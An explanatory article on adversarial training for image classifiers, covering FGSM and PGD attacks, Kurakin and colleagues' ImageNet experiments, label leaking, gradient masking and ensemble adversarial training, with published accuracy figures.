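# Adversarial training at scale: method, costs, hypersphere embedding and other variants, and resistance to stronger attacks

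## What are adversarial examples, and how does training on them work?

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models, mostly neural networks that recognise images, harder to fool. A program first alters pictures so that the network gets them wrong, and the network then learns from the altered pictures with their correct labels. The alterations are usually too small for a person to notice.

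Adversarial training grew out of a discovery about image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could take a picture a network recognised, alter it almost invisibly, and make the network give a wrong answer they had chosen. In one demonstration, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. They called such pictures adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster way to make them, fast enough to repeat throughout training. Attacks on learned classifiers are older than both papers; NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists attacks on spam filters from 2004.

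### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers in this field usually test on CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as frogs, cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

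The network passes those numbers through a series of layers. The second-to-last layer produces a vector, the image's features. The last layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

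The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each adjustable number increases. Training uses it to adjust the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Lecture notes from MIT describe an attack as nearly the same calculation, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The software that trains a network therefore already contains most of what an attacker needs.

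### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained, mostly with arithmetic, how a change that nobody can see could matter so much. The simplest possible classifier is a linear score, which multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

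Changing one value moves the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, which is negligible. But the attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. The score then moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the allowed change per value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values, which is very large for images.

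Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. Szegedy and colleagues saw this gap on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly classified, even though it made them hard for people to read.

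It is less clear whether this arithmetic explains deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the reasoning to carry over. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found more non-linearity in the direction of their attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the theory needs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say the field still has no widely accepted explanation. They propose superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing the others. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, builds on that idea but also treats the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. The linear argument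 is best read as an account of why an input with thousands of values gives an attacker so much room, not as a full theory of why networks fail. Adversarial training does not depend on having such a theory.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a defence is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck will beat any classifier, but this is an uninteresting result.

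The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The capability is usually a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the size of the change. Size needs a definition, and most work uses one of two norms, both of which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.
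- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. With a budget of 0.5 the attacker could move one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set the budgets that most papers now report. These are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. ImageNet is far larger than CIFAR-10, with 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories.

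Researchers use these budgets for convenience. Real attackers do not measure their changes in L∞, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited". They still defend it as a sensible first problem to solve, because a model that fails under tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands these tiny changes may still fail under realistic ones.

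A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights, and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker has little or nothing beyond the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind, since the attacker can use the same interface as any customer. In a transfer attack, which is one kind of black-box attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it, and sends them to the real target. This works because different networks make many of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one small network, and a second network of a different size misclassified 20.3% of them. Stronger random noise caused no errors in the second network. Researchers nonetheless test mainly against white-box attackers, because a model that withstands them should also withstand attackers who know less.

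A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy, in the strict definition that Croce and colleagues use, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can compute the strict figure for a network of useful size. Even for a single-layer network, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the strict figure, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and the budget used.

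The standard attack for measuring robustness is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, while their own record-setting model reached 74% under AutoAttack.

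### One step or many

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, a slow optimisation that they had to repeat for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the budget in advance and asked which change within it does the most damage. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) answers with a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct class, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The term ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, one slope per pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear score above, this is the attack that moved the score by 0.96, and no other allowed change does better. For a deep network, it is the best change only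 if the loss rises in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget, but it can work even when it is not the best. On MNIST, with a large budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so that the attack can follow the loss as it curves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used an attack of this kind, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard one under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step is

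xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, smaller than ε. The symbol Π is the projection. It takes any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget and puts it back at the nearest allowed value. Say a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, so that anything from 92 to 108 is legal. If the value has reached 107 and the next step of 2 takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. (Values must also stay between 0 and 255, or the result is not an image.) Mądry and colleagues begin from a random point inside the budget rather than from the original image. A number after the name gives the count of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty.

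PGD can miss the worst change because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks and each run climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and reached many different peaks, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. This made PGD a reasonable tool for training. They also conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which was too optimistic as a general rule, because Croce and Hein later found models on which ordinary PGD badly overestimates robustness.

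### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, S is the set of allowed changes, for instance every δ that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inner step, the max, finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss on an image, which is the problem of attacking the network. E averages this worst-case loss over images and their labels. The outer step, the min, searches for weights that make this average as low as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the max.

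In practice, the training program alters each batch of images to fool the current network, then updates the weights once on the altered images. It has to make new adversarial examples each time because the old ones were made against the network's earlier weights.

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change to the image depends on the weights. Under Danskin's theorem, this shortcut still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the inner step has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

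For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner step can be solved without a search, because the worst change reduces the classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example above, this is 0.96. Adversarial training then amounts to requiring the classifier to be right by a margin of at least 0.96, which it can achieve by separating the classes more widely or by shrinking its weights. Deep networks have no such formula, so how well the training works depends on how well its attack finds the worst change.

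In the earliest version, Szegedy and colleagues used the slow search to generate a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples and mixed them into the training data for a small MNIST network, which modestly reduced ordinary test error. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with FGSM and gave equal weight to the loss on clean and altered images. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained control networks on random noise of the same maximum size, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from choosing the harmful direction, not from altering the images as such. The 17.9% comes from a weak test, though, because the evaluation used the same one-step attack as the training.

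Mądry and colleagues put PGD with seven steps into the inner loop, and tested the resulting CIFAR-10 network against several attacks at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack on the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD-7, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD-20, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD-7, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD-7, transferred from a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

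The network has the same weights in every row, but reporting only the last row could have made it seem almost immune to attack. Running PGD for thirteen more steps lowered accuracy by another four points.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small datasets of small images. The year before, Kurakin and colleagues had already applied adversarial training to ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. They used one-step attacks in the inner loop.

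## How did Kurakin and colleagues bring adversarial training to ImageNet?

Kurakin and colleagues used Inception v3, a deep image classifier from the year before, for their ImageNet experiments. Their network classified images altered by a one-step attack almost as accurately as clean images, and it lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. A multi-step attack still defeated it almost completely. They also found that a flawed robustness test can make a network appear more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

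### The training recipe

Kurakin and colleagues kept most of the ordinary training procedure. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced Inception v3, describes training 50 copies of the network in parallel on batches of 32 images, with the RMSProp optimiser and a learning rate of 0.045. Kurakin and colleagues used the same settings on 50 machines. The machines updated the weights together, so each update used 1,600 images.

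Their addition takes place inside each batch of 32:

1. Take 16 of the images and use the network's current weights to compute an adversarial version of each.
2. Put the 16 adversarial images in place of their originals, and leave the other 16 images clean.
3. Update the weights once on the mixed batch.

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on the clean and altered versions of an image together. Here the altered version replaces the original, which keeps the batch at 32. The loss for the batch is

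Loss = [ Σ L(clean images) + λ · Σ L(adversarial images) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

where m is the batch size, k is the number of adversarial images, and λ sets how much each adversarial image counts compared with a clean one. The denominator turns the sum into a weighted average. With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, it comes to 16 + 4.8 = 20.8. The adversarial images therefore make up half the batch but carry only 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the weight, so the training still leans towards ordinary accuracy.

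Kurakin and colleagues settled on altering half the images in each batch and keeping the rest clean, partly to preserve clean accuracy. They varied k, the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32, and tested each network with a one-step attack at a budget of 8/255. With 4 adversarial images per batch, accuracy under attack rose from 27.8% to 69.4%, and clean accuracy did not fall. With 16, accuracy under attack reached 76.1%, while clean accuracy slipped from 78.2% to 77.6%. Altering all 32 brought no further robustness (75.9%) and cut clean accuracy to 76.3%.

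The other reason was batch normalisation, which the small networks in the first adversarial training experiments did not use. At each layer, it subtracts the batch's average from the network's internal values and divides by their spread, which makes deep networks easier to train. After training, the network uses the same running averages, collected during training, for every image. Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalisation at this scale, but found it important that each batch contain both clean and adversarial images. Presumably, averages from only one kind of image would work poorly for the other kind.

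Later work contradicted this advice. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compared the batch-normalisation averages in two ImageNet networks, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial images, and found them significantly different. Averages taken over a mixed batch may therefore fit neither kind. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, measured the damage on a 152-layer network that they trained with a multi-step attack. Against a 2,000-step attack at 16/255 that aimed for a random wrong class, the network kept 20.9% accuracy after training on mixed batches and 39.2% after training on adversarial images alone. When they brought the clean images back but normalised each kind separately, accuracy was 38.3%, so the damage came from the shared averages rather than the clean images. Kurakin and colleagues did not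 see this damage because they tested with one-step attacks, under which their mixed batches did as well as fully adversarial ones.

Kurakin and colleagues varied the perturbation budget ε from image to image, because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to changes of that size, and even smaller ones could fool it. A one-step attack moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so a fixed ε always produces patterns of the same strength, and the network can probably learn to cope with those patterns alone. The researchers drew each image's ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, took the absolute value, and allowed nothing above 16. Most budgets are therefore small, with about 72% of images getting less than 8 and about 40% less than 4.

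Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had used the same ceiling of 16 in an earlier paper, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The ceiling is still large, since 16/255 is four times the 4/255 that researchers now usually report for ImageNet.

Kurakin and colleagues trained on clean images only for the first 10,000 iterations, mostly so that one partly trained network could serve as the starting point for many experiments. They also tried introducing adversarial images from the start, or after 20,000 or 40,000 iterations. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points, but the longer delays lowered accuracy on the most heavily altered images by up to 4 points.

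Kurakin and colleagues stopped training at about 150,000 iterations because accuracy peaked between 130,000 and 150,000 and could then fall by a fraction of a percent. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report this as 187 passes over the training set in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The standard Inception v3 recipe took 100 passes.

Adversarial training also interacts with the usual protections against overfitting. Inception v3 normally trains with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Disabling one or both lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.1 to 0.5 points and raised accuracy on adversarial images by 1 to 1.5 points. Reducing weight decay, which keeps the weights small, lowered accuracy on both kinds of image.

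### Which attack to train on

A one-step attack needs one extra gradient for each altered image, so altering 16 images, half of each batch, adds roughly 50% to the computation needed for training. Training with a ten-step attack on the same images would take about six times the usual computation, a serious obstacle for a job that already occupied 50 machines.

The obvious one-step attack was FGSM, which raises the loss on the correct class. Kurakin and colleagues preferred a variant that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely:

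x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class with the lowest predicted probability for the clean image. The sign before ε is negative because the attack lowers the loss on this wrong class, which is the same as raising its probability. The formula does not use the correct label.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the idea of targeting the least likely class in their physical-world paper, for a different reason. Many ImageNet classes resemble one another, so an attack that only pushes the prediction away from the correct class may just make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack makes the model mistake a dog for something like an aeroplane.

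For training, the case for this variant was empirical. Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on several kinds of altered image for 90,000 iterations each and then tested them with FGSM:

| Images added in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| Random noise, ±ε on every value | 76.5% | 35.0% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM with the predicted class in place of the true class | 76.4% | 40.9% |
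| One step towards maximum uncertainty | 76.4% | 59.5% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |

Random noise gave no protection, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already found on MNIST. The network trained on FGSM images scored ten points higher under attack than on clean images, which shows that its wide apparent lead in robustness is an artefact. Training on images from either the random-class or the least-likely-class attack gave high accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. The two performed similarly, and Kurakin and colleagues used the least-likely-class attack for their main experiments.

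*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) rejected this choice and used FGSM in its experiments, on the grounds that adversarial training should use strong attacks. It tested FGSM against the least-likely-class and random-class variants and found that FGSM did the most damage, both to an ordinary network and to networks trained on any of the three. The argument has some merit, because raising the probability of an unlikely class only indirectly raises the loss on the correct one. But a strong attack is of little use in training if the network can learn to recognize its perturbations, as happened with FGSM on ImageNet.

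### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues called the artefact label leaking. In their full-length comparison, a network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean validation images correctly, and its accuracy rose to 88.7% under FGSM at 8/255. The attack therefore corrected the network's answer on at least 6,000 images in the validation set. As expected, a matching network trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack was less accurate under attack, falling from 77.3% on clean images to 73.4%.

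They attribute this to FGSM using the correct label to compute a change that is simple enough for the network to recognise. Suppose the network misclassifies a photograph of a husky as a malamute. FGSM computes the change that most reduces the evidence for "husky", the true label. A network trained on thousands of such changes can learn to recognise an attack on "husky" and classify the altered image as a husky. They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding adversarial image made without it.

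Two of their observations support this. The effect vanished with attacks that do not use the true label. It also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise. They then went back to the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked labels too, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test examples. The attack caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

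To avoid this problem, Kurakin and colleagues recommended testing robustness with one-step attacks that don't use the true label, instead of FGSM with the true label. One such attack is FGSM with the network's top prediction in place of the true class. This substitution is useful only for testing, because training with it gave 40.9% in the comparison above, barely better than no adversarial training.

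Keeping the true label out of training does not fully solve the problem. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, applied the least-likely-class recipe to CIFAR-10. Their 110-layer network reached 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at 16/255, although it had never trained on an FGSM image. They proposed that in a network trained this way, the gradient at the clean image predicts how the loss changes only over a very short distance. When they moved an image along that gradient by one to three units on the 0–255 scale, the new gradient pointed slightly backwards on average, so going further in the original direction lowered the loss. On this account, the attack overshoots, and the network need not be using a hidden label. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one FGSM accuracy no longer measures robustness.

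Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found that the mistake persists in tests of defences for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. These defences leave CLIP's weights alone and try to undo an attack by correcting each incoming image's features. Ordinary CLIP classified 66.5% of clean images correctly across twelve datasets. With a strong correction, measured accuracy under attack rose to 85.3%, and it was highest at the largest attack budget. The usual tests had attacked every image, including those CLIP already got wrong. The attack pushed these images away from their true classes, and the correction reversed the push and carried many of them into the true class. When Malik and colleagues applied the same correction to the misclassified images without attacking them first, almost none became correct. They propose attacking only the images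 that the undefended model gets right. For one defence at its published settings, the inflation was smaller, at most 4.5 points.

### Accuracy under one-step and multi-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues got the results below by training with the least-likely-class attack. The multi-step figures come from slightly earlier in training, when clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of the values shown.

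| Attack at 8/255 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step, least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Multi-step, away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Training on a one-step attack greatly improved the network's resistance to that attack. The improvement carried over to every other one-step attack Kurakin and colleagues tried.

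The cost in clean accuracy was 0.8 points, which surprised them a little, because on small datasets adversarial training had improved ordinary accuracy. They suggested that it acts as a regulariser, meaning something that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. This helps when a network has few examples and tends to memorise them. Networks on ImageNet usually struggle to fit even the training set, so the extra restriction does more harm than good. Their advice was to use adversarial training either when a model is overfitting or when attacks are a real concern. (Later methods that resist stronger attacks pay considerably more in clean accuracy.)

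Against one-step attacks, the adversarially trained network scored 73.5% at a budget of 2/255 and 74.5% at 8/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every smaller change. The one-step attack evidently missed harmful changes that its budget allowed.

The adversarially trained network remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Both multi-step attacks in the table move each pixel value by one unit per step, and they take ten steps for a budget of 8/255. The version that moves away from the true class, which Kurakin and colleagues call the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD without the random start. Under it, the adversarially trained network did about three points worse than the ordinary one. The least-likely-class version left it with 3.0% accuracy, against 1.8% for the ordinary network. An attacker can choose the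 more effective attack, so 3.0% is the better measure of the network's robustness, and almost all the apparent robustness was specific to one-step attacks. Even at 2/255, a change of less than 1% of the pixel range, accuracy under this attack was only 29.1%, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary network.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They speculated that much larger networks might be necessary. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet, which used the same Inception v3 architecture and the same 1,600 images per update. According to Tramèr and colleagues, one-step training had failed because the network learned to make the attack weak instead of learning to resist strong attacks.

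Kurakin and colleagues also tried changing the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit in a network applies to its input. One replacement raised accuracy under the multi-step least-likely-class attack from 8.0% to 25.8% at 4/255, but only from 3.1% to 6.5% at 8/255. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two points and reduced accuracy under the basic iterative method. They suggested using such functions as an additional defence, though these results seem to offer only weak support for that.

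Their adversarially trained Inception v3 can still be downloaded. The timm page *Model card for inception_v3.tf_adv_in1k* describes it as "adversarially trained on ImageNet-1k by paper authors", which does not guarantee general robustness.

### Deeper and wider networks

Kurakin and colleagues suspected that network size mattered partly because of their results with a deeper version of the network, which had two extra Inception blocks (the groups of layers that make up the network). After adversarial training, its accuracy under the one-step attack at 8/255 was 75.6%, about a point higher than the standard network's, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points instead of 0.8.

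Adding blocks changes several things about a network at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only width. They multiplied the number of filters, or pattern detectors, in every convolutional layer by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and outputs. At each value of ρ, they trained one network normally and one adversarially.

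Kurakin and colleagues compared networks of different widths by the ratio of adversarial accuracy to clean accuracy. Wider networks are more accurate on clean images, so comparing raw accuracy under attack would have been misleading. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not reduce accuracy, and a ratio above 1 suggests the attack is faulty, as with label leaking.

With ordinary training, robustness peaked at one width and was lower in narrower and wider networks. With adversarial training, robustness to one-step attacks kept rising with width, and the ratio approached 1 at twice the normal width. Robustness to multi-step attacks also rose with width, with some exceptions, but the ratio did not come close to 1 for any network.

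Kurakin and colleagues concluded that greater capacity helps, especially when combined with adversarial training. The multi-step results are better evidence for this than the one-step results, because a ratio near 1 under a one-step attack could mean either that a wide network resists the attack well or that it has become better at making the attack produce weak adversarial examples.

### Transfer between networks

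The failure against multi-step attacks would matter more if black-box attackers could exploit it too. These attackers often rely on transfer attacks, so Kurakin and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed.

They used four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. For each pair, they altered 1,000 test images to fool one network at a budget of 16/255. They kept the images that this network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and counted how many of those the other network also got wrong.

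- FGSM examples transferred in 47% to 59% of cases.
- Examples from the basic iterative method transferred in 30% to 46% of cases.
- Examples from the multi-step least-likely-class attack transferred in only 9% to 15% of cases.

The order is reversed on the network for which the attacker made the examples. The multi-step least-likely-class attack fooled that network more than 99% of the time, and FGSM was the least successful of the three. Kurakin and colleagues suggested a possible reason but did not test it. Many small steps may fit an example too closely to the weights of one network. They also found that transfer becomes more likely as the budget grows, which gives a black-box attacker good reason to make large changes. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 hardly changed how many examples fooled the source network, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%.

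Adversarial training stops one-step attacks, and multi-step attacks transfer poorly, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an adversarially trained network should have some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

The argument has a gap, because all four networks in the transfer experiment had been trained normally. Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, later tested the adversarially trained Inception v3. It misclassified 26.6% of images under a white-box one-step attack at about the same budget, and 36.3% when they transferred one-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v4. If the white-box figure reflected real robustness, an attack made without access to the network should not have worked better than one made with access. Over a wider set of transferred attacks, the network's worst error rate was 40.8%, compared with 22.0% on clean images. The worst rate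 for an ordinary Inception v3 was 51.2%. The adversarially trained network had some protection against black-box attacks, but much less than its one-step results had suggested.

Tramèr and colleagues agreed that multi-step examples transferred less well than FGSM examples, but this too depended on the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes a multi-step attack that carries over part of each step's direction into the next. Its examples, made on six networks at once with 20 steps and a budget of 16, fooled a seventh network more than 40% of the time, even though Tramèr and colleagues had trained that network, an Inception v3, to resist transferred attacks.

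## Why did one-step training fail against multi-step attacks, and what replaced it?

One-step adversarial training lowers the network's loss on the images that a one-step attack produces. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust, so that no allowed change to an image does much harm, or because the loss surface curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient points the attacker in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that, for a flexible enough network, both are optimal solutions to the training problem, so the objective does not favor the robust one. They compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective by unintended means.

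### How a network can spoil a one-step attack

Take a single pixel value that an attacker may move by up to 8 units either way, and suppose the loss runs in straight lines between these points:

| Change to the pixel value | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

At the original image, the loss falls as the pixel value rises. FGSM therefore lowers the value by the full 8 units and reaches a loss of 0.1, which is less than the loss on the clean image. Because the loss on this "adversarial" image is so low, training barely changes the weights. But raising the value by 8 gives a loss of 2.9, at which the network assigns the correct class a probability of only about 5.5%. That change is also within the budget, but FGSM misses it because a dip in the loss, two units wide, reverses the slope at the original image.

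Suppose the attacker first moves 4 units in a random direction, then computes the gradient. Half the time the random step leads to +4, where the slope points towards +8, and the remaining 4 units complete the attack. Tramèr and colleagues built a similar attack that uses half the budget for a random step and half for one gradient step. At a budget of 16/256, it cut the accuracy of the one-step-trained Inception v3 from 73.4% to 35.2%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step left accuracy at 41.7%, so the gradient at the original image gave the attacker a worse first step than a random direction did. On an ordinary Inception v3, the attack with two gradient steps did more damage.

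(The sketch is unfair to multi-step attacks, because small steps from the original image would get stuck near −1. A real image has thousands of values, and small steps can usually find a way around the dip, which is why multi-step attacks beat this network so thoroughly.)

Other measurements support this explanation. On the ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but on the adversarially trained one it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack. One-step examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. An ordinary Inception v4 classified 68.9% of them correctly, compared with 60.8% of those made on an ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only learned to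 recognise one-step perturbations, those perturbations should still have fooled other networks as often as before.

Researchers call this gradient masking. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes it as breaking the attacker's optimiser while leaving the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. An attacker can then get around it by making examples on another network. Adversarial training often masks gradients by accident, though some defences do it on purpose.

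The effect can be total. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255, and it scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD-7. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss within the budget departs from the straight line that the gradient predicts. After training with one or two PGD steps, the largest departure was around 10, which is enormous when a loss of 4.6 already means a probability of 1%. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. (The collapse can also come suddenly, partway through one-step training, and researchers then call it catastrophic overfitting.)

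### Taking examples from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. A network in training can weaken attacks computed from its own gradients, but it can't affect attacks computed on an already trained network with fixed weights. For each batch, they randomly picked either the current network or one of two or three fixed networks, and used it to make the one-step examples. The fixed networks' gradients can be computed once in advance, so each batch can take less computation on average than in ordinary one-step training. However, their Inception v3 needed 280 passes over the data instead of 187.

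They then transferred several kinds of attack from networks that had played no part in the training:

| Network | Clean accuracy | One-step, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
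| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training raised accuracy against transferred attacks by about seven points on both architectures and slightly lowered clean accuracy. It did little against a multi-step attacker with access to the weights. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reports 1.3% accuracy for the ensemble-trained Inception v3 under such attacks, no better than the 1.5% for the one-step-trained version. The protection against transferred attacks also depended on which network was used to make the examples. The paper reports that the 66.6% in the table fell to 47.1% when that network had been trained on multi-step attacks.

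A public competition at NIPS 2017 exposed the same weakness. Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy images. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, which let other teams compute gradients on it, and the winning attack team did so. Kurakin and colleagues report that the network ranked 56th in the final round, with an average accuracy of 77.3% but only 1.9% against the most damaging attack.

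The winning defence also scored much lower in the worst case, at 11.8% compared with 95.3% on average. The best worst-case score, 53.6%, went to a team that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the published ensemble-trained network.

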